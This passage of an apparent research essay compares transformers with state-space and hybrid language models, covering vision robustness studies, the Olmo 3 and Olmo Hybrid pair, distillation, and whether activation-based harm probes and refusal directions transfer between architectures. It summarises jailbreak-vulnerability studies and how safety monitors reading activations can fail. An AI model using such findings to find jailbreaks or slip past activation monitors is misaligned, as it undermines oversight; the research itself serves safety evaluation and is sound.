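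Architecture can't explain that difference, because both versions have the same one. The effect varied between models, though, and distillation made Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B more resistant to the same kind of attack. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the distillation reduced resistance where it fell. The cause might be the new reasoning habits, or the new training data might have contained too few refusals to preserve the old behavior.

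### A worked case from image recognition

Image-recognition researchers have had this dispute for longer, and they can train their networks many times because each run takes little compute. Around 2021, several groups reported that vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them by attention, were more robust than convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these comparisons were unfair because they often set a CNN with about 25 million weights against a transformer with about 86 million, and the two had been trained differently.

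Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a standard CNN, with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. They trained both models for 100 passes through ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The two reached almost the same accuracy, 76.9 percent for ResNet-50 and 76.8 percent for DeiT-S.

The first test was adversarial robustness. An adversarial attack makes changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but are chosen to make the network misclassify it. After both networks were trained on such images, DeiT-S classified 40.3 percent correctly under a strong attack and ResNet-50 classified 32.3 percent. When Bai and colleagues replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother version used in the transformer, ResNet-50 also reached 40.3 percent.

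The researchers describe changing the activation function as adopting the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of a network's fixed structure, so they actually changed the architecture. The result shows that the transformer's advantage did not require attention. Swapping actual parts of the recipe hurt both networks. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimizer, and DeiT-S fell from 40.3 to 31.9 percent with the CNN's recipe. Architecture and recipe therefore interact strongly, and training both networks with identical settings would have made one look bad, depending on whose settings the researchers chose.

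The training recipe did explain another of DeiT-S's advantages. When an attacker covered up to a tenth of the image with textured patches, DeiT-S classified 47.7 percent correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7 percent. But DeiT-S had been trained on altered images, and ResNet-50 had not. One of the alterations, CutMix, pastes a piece of one picture into another, which helps prepare a model for this attack. When ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix and RandAug, which applies random distortions, its accuracy rose to 52.4 percent.

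The transformer still performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images. ImageNet-A contains photographs taken in difficult conditions, ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other damage to images, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures of objects but keeps their shapes.

| Network and recipe | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
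|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

Better training closed roughly a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and about half on the other two tests. The rest remained when Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs, and ResNet-50 scored 5.2 percent on ImageNet-A. They concluded that the transformer's attention-based design was the key to its robustness on these images.

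The size of that advantage depends heavily on what the researcher matches. Trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 100, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, but it had also become more accurate on ordinary images. Bai and colleagues therefore compared it with ResNet-101, a CNN of similar accuracy and about twice the size. The lead fell to 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, and from 7.5 to 3.0 points on ImageNet-C. They still describe the transformer as much more robust, which seems too strong for ImageNet-A at equal accuracy.

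Two members of the same team later showed that attention was not essential. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, trained every network with the same recipe and changed the CNN's design one part at a time. They cut the image into patches at the input, enlarged the filters, and removed some of the activation and normalization layers. The resulting CNN, which had no attention, scored 18.6 percent on Stylized-ImageNet against 16.2 for the transformer DeiT-S, and 33.0 against 29.1 on a collection of sketches.

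Much of the improvement came from the patches. In one of the CNNs, large patches alone raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6 to 17.0 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79.7 to 78.5 percent. Bai and colleagues were right that architecture explained much of the gap, but they credited the wrong part of the architecture. The same mistake would be easy to make with language models, because a transformer and an SSM usually differ in more than the mechanism that moves information between positions. A matched comparison of the two complete models can't show which difference matters.

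ResNet-50 was also an old design by then. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, argued that using it put CNNs at an unfair disadvantage, so they used the more modern ConvNeXt instead. They compared ConvNeXt with a transformer under each of two kinds of training. Supervised networks learn from labeled images, while CLIP networks learn to match images with captions. Within each kind of training, the CNN and the transformer had nearly the same size and ImageNet accuracy.

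ConvNeXt and the transformer were about equally robust on average. ConvNeXt did better on computer-generated images with both supervised and CLIP training. It also relied more on texture and less on shape than the transformer, but this difference was much smaller with CLIP training. With supervised training, ConvNeXt was better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matched its actual accuracy, but with CLIP training the transformer was slightly better calibrated.

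An earlier study had attributed calibration mainly to architecture, but Vishniakov and colleagues suspect that training data and objective matter more, since both CLIP networks were overconfident. They couldn't tell whether the data or the objective was responsible, because the CLIP and supervised networks had been trained on different images and with different objectives. The team used networks that others had already trained, so it could not control the amount or quality of the data.

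### Agreement with human judgments

Vision researchers also use the phrase "human alignment", to describe how closely a network matches people in which images it treats as similar. This differs from the alignment of goals, since a network could match people perfectly and still help with any harmful task. The research is useful here because it includes unusually large comparisons of the effects of architecture with those of training objective and data.

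Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used 1.46 million answers from people who picked the odd one out of three images. For each network, they found the two images with the most similar internal representations and treated the third as the network's choice. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. Because people disagree with one another, the best achievable score was about 67 percent.

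A network's ImageNet accuracy barely correlated with its agreement with people (0.099). To separate the causes, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared groups of networks that differed in one factor. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives differed substantially in their agreement with people. Networks with different architectures but the same objective agreed with people about equally, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied widely. The number of weights made no visible difference either. Networks trained on captioned images or on larger, more varied collections generally agreed with people better, particularly after a simple adjustment fitted to the human answers.

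In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) tested which parts of a representation recur across networks. They broke networks' internal activity into more than 200,000 dimensions and measured how well other networks could predict each one. One group contained 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet. Another contained nine ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks, such as recognizing objects or solving jigsaw puzzles.

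Most dimensions appeared in only one network. A small number recurred in nearly all of them, and these best matched brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. This held about equally well whether the networks differed in architecture or in task. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, but those resembled brain activity much less, so the match required some kind of learning.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, analyzed 162 networks with a similar aim. Networks whose dimensions recurred more often in other networks also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. The team then tested whether architecture, objective or data determined how universal a network's dimensions were and concluded that no single factor did.

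Among 64 networks with the same training task and data, the estimated share of variation due to architecture was 7 percent and not statistically significant, but the confidence interval reached 29 percent. The group included only six networks of one type and three of another, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

The objective had a large effect in one comparison, where the type of task accounted for about 60 percent of the variation among 23 copies of ResNet-50 trained on different visual tasks. In a comparison of nine transformers with three objectives, the estimate was 38 percent, which was not significant with so few networks. Mahner and colleagues also chose very different ranges of objectives for the two comparisons. The ResNet-50 tasks ranged from removing noise to recognizing objects, while the transformers' objectives were two established methods and a combination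 of them.

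## Keeping the recipe and changing the architecture

Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, which Ai2 released in late 2025 and March 2026 respectively, are the closest thing to a matched pair of language models at a realistic size. Olmo 3 is a transformer, but only 8 of its 32 layers use full attention. The other 24 use sliding-window attention, which takes less compute because each position can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Ai2 made the hybrid by replacing those 24 layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and leaving the 8 full-attention layers in place.

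Both models therefore keep direct access to early text, which a pure SSM lacks, so findings about hybrids from this pair may not hold for pure SSMs.

### How a Gated DeltaNet layer works

A Gated DeltaNet layer stores associations in a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size and edits the matrix at each token. Merrill and colleagues use this version:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

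The key $k_t$, value $v_t$ and query $q_t$ play the same roles as in attention. The layer also produces two numbers between 0 and 1 for each token, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$. Their effect is easiest to see by looking up the current key right after the update. Since $k_t$ has length one,

$$S_t k_t = \alpha_t(1 - 2\beta_t)\, S_{t-1} k_t + v_t$$

Suppose a program sets x to 3 and later to 5, and the layer uses the same key both times. If $\beta_t$ is one half, the lookup returns only the new value. If $\beta_t$ is near zero, it returns a mixture of the two. If $\beta_t$ is near one, the old value comes back with its sign reversed, which helps the layer track something that alternates between two states, like a light switch. $\alpha_t$ gradually fades the whole matrix. The matrix has limited room, so once it holds many associations, their keys overlap and lookups become unreliable.

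This makes the layer good at state tracking, or following a situation through a series of changes. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do the hardest kinds of state tracking, such as following a ball through a shell game, over arbitrarily long sequences. A recurrent network can, but it cannot recall an arbitrary item from a list too long for its state. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve problems that need both abilities, such as following a series of swaps to find out which item in a long list to look up. When they trained small models on this task, only the hybrid stayed accurate as the lists and swap sequences grew longer.

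### What Ai2 matched

The two models have the same tokenizer and number of layers and train at nearly the same speed, but they differ in more than the 24 replaced layers.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Width of each layer | 4,096 | 3,840 |
| Pretraining data | 7B model's mix | improved mix from the 32B Olmo 3 |
| Learning rate | custom piecewise schedule | standard cosine schedule |
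| Middle stage of training | one run | two runs, merged, with extra data filtering and twice the batch size |
| Position encoding for long texts | adjusted | removed |

Of these differences, the data mix is the most worrying, because better data could produce the same gains as a better architecture. Merrill and colleagues started a hybrid run on the older mix, however, and saw similar trends early on. They also note that the two learning-rate schedules stay close for most of training. More differences accumulate after pretraining, so comparisons of the later models isolate the effect of architecture less well than comparisons during pretraining.

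The same team ran a stricter experiment on smaller models, with identical data and optimizer settings at seven sizes from 60 million to about one billion weights. At the largest size, the transformer needed 0.682 bits per byte to predict the answers to a set of test questions, where lower is better. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid needed 0.669, but a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers needed 0.698. The two hybrids were thus further apart than the better one was from the transformer, and a safety result for one hybrid might not hold for another. (The models' exact sizes varied somewhat, and settings developed for a transformer may suit Mamba-2 badly.)

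The advantage is better established than its cause. In theory, the advantage comes from the sign reversal, but hybrids without the reversal did about as well, at 0.667. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that some other property of the layer may be responsible.

### What changed in pretraining

Merrill and colleagues found that the hybrid saved 49 percent of training tokens as measured by MMLU, but only 35 percent as measured by loss on ordinary web text. The size of the saving therefore depends on the measure, even when both measures are of capability.

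The ranking also depended on the stage of training. After pretraining, the hybrid scored higher in mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but lower in code (17.1 to 19.6) and general question answering. After the middle stage, which adds concentrated code and mathematics data, it scored higher in all of Ai2's main categories, including code (32.9 to 32.1).

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked for the source of the hybrid's advantage. They gave both 7B models the same books, articles, code and web pages, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the actual next token at every position. For each token they subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's, so a positive gap favors the hybrid.

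The hybrid's lead averaged 0.038 on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 on function words, such as "the" and "of". A lead of 0.038 in natural log units means the hybrid gave the right word about 4 percent more probability. The lead was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones. It shrank toward zero on long phrases that had already appeared in the text, where a model can succeed by copying.

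Li and Merrill then built artificial texts to test these abilities separately. In one, the model had to remember which of two people had a certain attribute, with up to 1,024 tokens in between. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some. In another, the model had to predict the closing bracket that matched an earlier opening one, and the transformer did better at every distance.

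The better data mix could explain part of the lead on content words, but it is a less natural explanation for the pattern in brackets and copying. A related split also appeared in three one-billion-weight models with matched data: a transformer, a hybrid and a recurrent network with no attention. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent network had nearly the same average loss. But the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher on continuations of repeated five-token phrases, and lower on content words that it could not copy.

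Architectures with equal loss can thus differ systematically, as the argument from rare tokens suggested. Some of these differences could plausibly matter for safety. For example, a chatbot has to recall the exact wording of a rule, which resembles copying, and track whether a request came from its user or from a document it is reading, which resembles state tracking. Li and Merrill did not test either situation.

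### Reusing the post-training recipe

Ai2 then applied most of Olmo 3's post-training to the hybrid. It fine-tuned the model on long reasoning, then on direct answers, and finally gave it preference training. It used the same data as Olmo 3 for the last two stages and added some examples of tool use to the reasoning data.

After the reasoning stage, the hybrid scored 80.5 on MMLU and Olmo 3 scored 74.9. On two years of the AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, the hybrid scored 2.4 and 3.4 points lower than Olmo 3. These gaps are small, but a much larger one appeared later.

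| Test | Olmo 3, fine-tuned | Olmo 3, after preference training | Hybrid, fine-tuned | Hybrid, after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 66.7 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 47.3 | 57.3 |

The same preference data raised Olmo 3's MATH score by 14.5 points and the hybrid's by 6.2. On AIME 2024, both models started at 6.7, and Olmo 3 gained 16.8 points while the hybrid gained 3.4, so Olmo 3 improved more in both absolute and relative terms. The recipe's effect seems to depend on the architecture. However, Ai2 trained each model only once, and the base models also differed in their data and middle stage of training, so those differences may explain part of the gap.

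Nathan Lambert, who led the post-training, offers an explanation in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. Much of the early post-training data consists of answers from stronger "teacher" models, and the best model is not always the best teacher. Lambert guesses that the hybrid is a different enough student to need different teachers.

Ai2 could test this by training both base models on answers from several teachers. If the hybrid caught up when trained on one teacher's answers, a developer could fix the problem by changing the data. The timing fits the guess only loosely, because the models performed about equally well in mathematics after fine-tuning on direct answers, and a gap appeared during preference training.

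Immature software may also have lowered the hybrid's scores. Ai2 ran its tests with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and the hybrid's scores fell sharply unless the team turned off two of the program's optimizations. Merrill and colleagues suspect that one of these optimizations introduces tiny numerical differences, which compound because a recurrent layer computes each state from the previous one. The team got similar scores with that optimization back on when it stored the state at higher precision. If errors build up this way, long chains of reasoning would suffer most, which is where the hybrid was weakest.

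A safety comparison could go wrong for the same reason. If rounding errors made a hybrid lose track of a safety instruction, an evaluator might blame the architecture for a fault in the software.

The workarounds also slowed the hybrid so much that reinforcement learning would have taken more computation than for Olmo 3, Interconnects reported when the hybrid was released. Later fixes recovered much of the speed, but Ai2's released hybrids were not trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore lacks the training stage where theory gives the least reason to expect two architectures to converge.

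### Copying a transformer into another architecture

A developer can train one architecture to imitate another instead of giving both the same data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Knowledge Distillation from Transformers to Subquadratic Language Models*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025) started with SmolLM-360M, a small transformer. To make each student model, they replaced the attention layers with one of eight alternatives whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length, and kept the rest of the network. They then trained each student on three billion tokens of web text to predict the next token and to match the original transformer's probabilities for it.

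The researchers also tried an extra stage that pushed the student's internal activations toward the teacher's. As a control, they put a transformer student through the same procedure.

| Student | Average score, matching outputs only | Average score, matching activations first |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 49.2 | 53.7 |
| xLSTM | 49.5 | 50.4 |
| DeltaNet | 49.3 | 47.8 |

The teacher scored 53.7 on the same six tests. With output matching alone, architecture made almost no difference to the students' scores. Matching activations raised the transformer's score by 4.5 points and that of xLSTM, a recurrent design, by 1.0, but lowered DeltaNet's. Activation matching seems to work best when the student can represent information in the same way as the teacher.

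DeltaNet scored low, even though a close relative did best in Ai2's experiments. The architecture that learns most from text may not be the one that best copies a transformer, although the two studies used very different models and training.

Haller and colleagues report that, with activation matching, the eight alternatives recovered between 89 and 95 percent of the teacher's average score. These percentages overstate how much carried over, because five of the six tests are multiple-choice and a model that guesses would get an average score of about 29. Counting only the points above that guessing score, the alternatives recovered roughly 76 to 89 percent.

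The losses also varied by benchmark. The best student, an xLSTM that had also learned to imitate the teacher's attention patterns, nearly matched the teacher on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, scoring 71.0 to the teacher's 71.5. On LAMBADA, where the model must use a whole passage to predict its last word, the student scored 35.7 to the teacher's 41.3.

None of these tests measures refusal or honesty. Ordinary web text contains few harmful requests followed by refusals, so a student could match its teacher closely on it and still lose the teacher's safety training. To carry that training over, a developer would probably need to include harmful requests in the imitation data, then test the student on kinds of harmful request that the data left out.

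### Similar in which respects?

The Olmo pair gives some evidence on instruction following, which is closer to alignment than mathematics is. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length. The hybrid was 2.5 points ahead after the reasoning stage, level after fine-tuning on direct answers, and 1.5 points behind after preference training. With only about 500 prompts, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

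The models followed formatting instructions similarly well but differed more on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. After preference training, the hybrid scored 56.3 and Olmo 3 scored 43.3. The same preference data helped the hybrid more in chat and the transformer more in mathematics.

Ai2 has not published an alignment comparison of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, the best-matched pair of language models. The model card for the hybrid after preference training, *Olmo Hybrid Instruct DPO 7B*, lists safety scores of 89.2, 90.2 and 87.3 for successive stages of Olmo 3, but none for either hybrid. Merrill and colleagues state that they did not consider what the change of architecture means for safety. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) report evidence from other models that internal representations of refusal carry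 over between architectures once researchers re-estimate them, but shared representations don't guarantee equal refusal rates.

### The missing test

Measurements for one side of a first comparison already exist. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B gave unsafe answers at each stage of training. On the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, the rate was 39.0 percent for the base model and 3.0 percent after fine-tuning on direct answers. Preference training then raised the unsafe rate, although Ai2's own safety score for the model improved slightly at the same stage.

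Someone could run the same requests through the hybrid now, at the three post-training stages that both models have. The evaluator should store the hybrid's state at high precision and include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The preference stage deserves particular attention because its effects on mathematics and chat differed so much between the two models.

This quick test could reveal a large difference but not show that architecture caused it, because Ai2 pretrained each model only once. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show how much a single run can matter. They pretrained one-billion-weight transformers on 25 data mixes, with three seeds per mix, and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. They measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each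 of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

Two models from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. A new pretraining seed with the same data lowered the correlation to 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. The data mattered more for how often a model failed, accounting for an estimated 49 percent of the variation, against 32 percent for the pretraining run. So a hybrid and a transformer could be vulnerable to different jailbreaks simply because they came from different pretraining runs.

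A proper test would pretrain each architecture several times. The three one-billion-weight models in Li and Merrill's study are a convenient starting point. Adding two more pretraining seeds for each would give nine base models, and running the same safety training twice on each, separately, would produce 18 chatbots. If the rate of harmful answers has a standard deviation of $s$ points across pretraining runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about $1.4s$. With three runs per architecture, the difference between two architectures' averages has a standard error of about $0.8s$.

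The researchers should then repeat the safety training with different numbers of examples, say 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. If a gap between the architectures closed as the examples increased, the worse one would only need more safety data. If the gap remained, they could add examples of the kinds of request on which the models differ, to test whether the original data had left it unclear how to respond to them. They should also include prompts with a safety rule thousands of tokens before the request it applies to, because the pure recurrent network is the most likely to fail to retain the rule.

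Chang and colleagues' figures also provide a baseline for the result. If the jailbreak vulnerabilities of transformers and hybrids trained on the same data had a correlation near 0.81, changing the architecture would matter no more in this respect than changing the seed. A much lower correlation would be evidence that architecture has an effect, even if both kinds of model gave harmful answers equally often.

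## Testing whether safety-related representations carry over to state-space models

Alignability includes how much work it takes to verify that a model behaves as intended. Some of that work uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes text. A company might run a monitor that reads a transformer's activations and flags requests that appear harmful. If SSMs represent harm and refusal in much the same way, the company could switch to one and keep its monitor after some adjustment. Otherwise it would have to build a new monitor, and verification would take more work even if the two models refused exactly the same requests.

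### Three transformer tools on recurrent networks

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability methods on Mamba and two of them on RWKV, another recurrent design with a fixed-size state. The methods all work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Mamba and RWKV have one too, so the methods needed no redesign. For two of the methods, the researchers could compare Mamba with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same dataset.

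Contrastive activation addition steers a model toward a behavior by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model answers. The vector is the average activation on examples of the behavior minus the average on examples of its opposite. Across seven behaviors, steering changed a behavior's probability by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, and it had little or no effect on refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Among larger models, RWKV responded less than the transformer Llama 2 on those two behaviors, though more steadily. Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent networks to be easier to steer because they compress the past into a single state. Adding a vector to that state did change behavior, but combining it with ordinary steering helped only slightly more than ordinary steering alone.

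The tuned lens trains a small translator for each layer that converts the layer's activations into the token the model would predict if it stopped there. This worked well on both recurrent designs, and the predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. Mamba's early layers were harder to read, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to its use of the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Transformers can also be built this way.

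The remaining method uses linear probes to find out what a model knows when its answer is false. A linear probe gives each activation vector $h(x)$ a score, using weights $w$ and a constant $b$ learned from labeled examples:

$$s(x) = w^{\top} h(x) + b, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_+) > s(x_-)\big)$$

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property, $x_+$, scores higher than one without it, $x_-$. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

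Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM, a transformer, to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could identify the true answers to hard questions with Bob. A standard probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. On the related task of detecting when the model was answering in its unreliable mode, the score was higher for BTLM (0.84) than for Mamba (0.79).

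The tools therefore worked about as well on Mamba as on a transformer trained on the same text, but the steering results provide little evidence that they would also work for refusal. Paulo and colleagues did not test methods for tracing circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation.

### Matching features one by one

Probes can work on two models even if the models organize information differently. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare models in finer detail. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. These items are called features, and many respond to something recognizable, such as the phrase "more or less".

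The researchers used Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which share a tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset. They ran both on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.681. Random features with the same sparsity would average about 0.2 at most.

Two further comparisons make the 0.681 easier to interpret. When Wang and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the same Pythia model, the average was 0.806, so the method itself loses a good deal. It was 0.725 for a second Pythia trained from a different random seed. Changing the seed thus lowered the correlation by 0.081, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by only another 0.044. (This may slightly flatter Mamba, which has twice as many layers as Pythia and so offered more candidates for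 each match.)

Simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark, matched better than complex ones, and harm is presumably a complex feature. A low correlation is also ambiguous, because two features can share a theme and still respond most strongly to different examples, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as unique to one architecture.

They also traced how Mamba completes a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, both architectures tend to predict "B". Both store A and B together and look up the pair when A returns, but Mamba joins neighboring tokens with a short convolution and writes the result into its state one token late. Searching for B in Mamba's state at B's own position could therefore miss it.

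Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report a much higher match rate, with 99.98 percent of Mamba features aligned to a feature in a small Pythia model. They measured how often two features were active on the same tokens and counted a pair as aligned if the overlap exceeded 0.35. The figure means little because they chose that cutoff after seeing that the best matches ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41, and they had no estimate of the overlap to expect by chance.

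Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found that a single direction accounts for a large share of the variation in a transformer's residual stream, while Mamba spreads the variation over many directions. Feature matching would miss this difference. Attention seems to be responsible, because in Jamba2, a hybrid model, each attention layer made one direction more dominant and the Mamba layers after it gradually reversed the change.

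On general text, activations in the two architectures were not arranged very similarly overall. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found much more similarity when they used only sentences about one kind of fact, such as people's occupations. Removing the dominant directions also hurt probes about equally in both architectures, so those directions don't seem to hold most of the factual content. These results are encouraging for monitors that detect a single concept, although the facts tested were unrelated to safety.

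### Moving a harm probe from Llama to Falcon-Mamba

The most direct evidence about safety comes from Bosco and Srinivasan, who trained a harm probe on a transformer and used it on an SSM. They also compared refusal directions, which they calculated by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction does not capture all of refusal, and Bosco and Srinivasan treat theirs as the main one among several.)

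A probe cannot simply move between models, because the 500th number in a Llama activation has no particular relation to the 500th in a Falcon-Mamba activation. Bosco and Srinivasan gave both models the same prompts and put the activations into two matrices, $X_s$ for the source model and $X_t$ for the target, with one column per prompt. They then found the rotation that brought the two closest together:

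$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert_F$$

A rotation preserves all distances and angles among the source activations, so it can match them exactly to the target activations only if the two sets already have the same shape, that is, $X_s^{\top}X_s = X_t^{\top}X_t$. A flexible linear map can also stretch and squash the activations. With fewer prompts than dimensions, it can usually map the source activations exactly onto any set of target activations, even random ones. A good fit would then be weak evidence of a shared representation, because the map itself could have created the target's harm direction.

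(Bosco and Srinivasan first rescaled each dimension of each model separately, so the whole procedure is not perfectly rigid. But the rescaling doesn't depend on the other model or on which prompts are harmful.)

The probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B separated harmful from harmless prompts in Falcon-Mamba-7B with an AUROC of 1.00, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. The transferred probe also scored 1.00 on pairs of prompts matched for wording and length, where a probe limited to surface features scored 0.54. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation by pairing Llama's activation for one prompt with Falcon-Mamba's for a different prompt, the transferred probe's AUROC fell to 0.33.

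Two perfect scores can hide differences, so they also ran a harder test with XSTest, which sorts its unsafe prompts into eight categories. They fitted the probes and the rotation on seven categories and tested on the eighth. The probe transferred from Llama and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged 0.95. Both scored lowest on discrimination, at 0.75 for the transferred probe and 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own. We would expect this shared weakness if the two models have more in common than a crude split between harmful and harmless.

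However, the test with mismatched prompts is less demanding than it looks. Correct pairing matches harmful prompts with harmful ones and harmless with harmless, so it gives the fit some information about where the target model represents harm. Random mismatching removes that information as well as the match between individual prompts. A stricter control would mismatch prompts only within each group, and a stricter test would fit the rotation on ordinary text without harmful requests.

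The Llama probe also scored 1.00 on RWKV-6 and on the hybrid Zamba2-7B, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 with mismatched prompts. Only one safety-trained version of each was available to test, so these results could be specific to those models.

### Where to read harm inside an SSM

Bosco and Srinivasan also probed the separate parts of Falcon-Mamba's layers. Mamba's version of the state-space update includes a step size, $\Delta_t$:

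$$h_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

where $A$ and $D$ are fixed after training and the other coefficients depend on the current token. The step size $\Delta_t$ has no counterpart in a transformer. When it is large, the layer forgets more of its old state and takes in more of the current token. On the prompts matched for wording, the probes scored as follows:

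| Part of the layer | AUROC for harm |
|---|---|
| Step size $\Delta$ | 0.95 |
| $B$, which controls what the token writes | 0.79 |
| $C$, which controls what the layer reads out | 0.78 |
| Output of the whole block | 0.99 |

A probe shows where information is present but not where the network computes it. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced $\Delta$ with a constant, harm was just as easy to detect with a probe at the block's output, so information about harm must also reach the output by other routes.

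They conclude that the architectures share a representation of refusal but that it should be read from the attention layer's output in a transformer and from the state-space block's output in Mamba, in both cases before the network adds that output to the residual stream. Intervention experiments support this conclusion, since directions estimated at these places influenced refusal much more reliably than directions estimated in the residual stream.

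A monitor that only detects harm can read from more places in the model, at least in a transformer, where a probe on Llama's residual stream also scored 1.00. But a probe can fail if it reads from the wrong place. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), probes on the raw final state of a small Mamba gave every input the most common label.

A model can recognize harmful requests without refusing them. Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harmful requests from the step size in five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion weights, none of which had safety training. They could also do so perfectly in Codestral-Mamba, a programming model that had only light safety training and rarely refuses harmful requests. The ability to distinguish harmful requests thus seems to come from pretraining, while refusal depends on what the developer does afterward.

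### A weaker match for Mamba

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared five small base models and found that Mamba differed most from the other four, which were all transformers. They wrote 200 short texts of ten kinds, such as questions, statements of fact and nonsense, and used the 160 that were neither code nor foreign-language text for their main comparison. For each text, they checked whether two models had the same nearest neighbor, meaning the other text with the most similar activations. They did this without fitting a map between the models' activations.

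| Share of texts with the same nearest neighbor, final layer | First set of texts | Second set of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of transformers | 0.388 | 0.474 |
| Pairs that include Mamba | 0.230 | 0.306 |

The score expected by chance is about 0.006, so even Mamba agreed with the transformers far more than unrelated models would. But in both sets, the four pairs that included Mamba had the lowest scores of the ten.

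Mamba and Pythia-1.4B, one of the transformers, were trained on the same dataset, yet they agreed less than pairs of transformers from different organizations, which were trained on different data. This is some evidence that the architecture, rather than the training data, is responsible for the lower agreement. But the comparison included only one SSM, so any peculiarity of that model would look like an effect of the architecture. Gabriel and colleagues also averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text, which they note may suit Mamba less well than the transformers.

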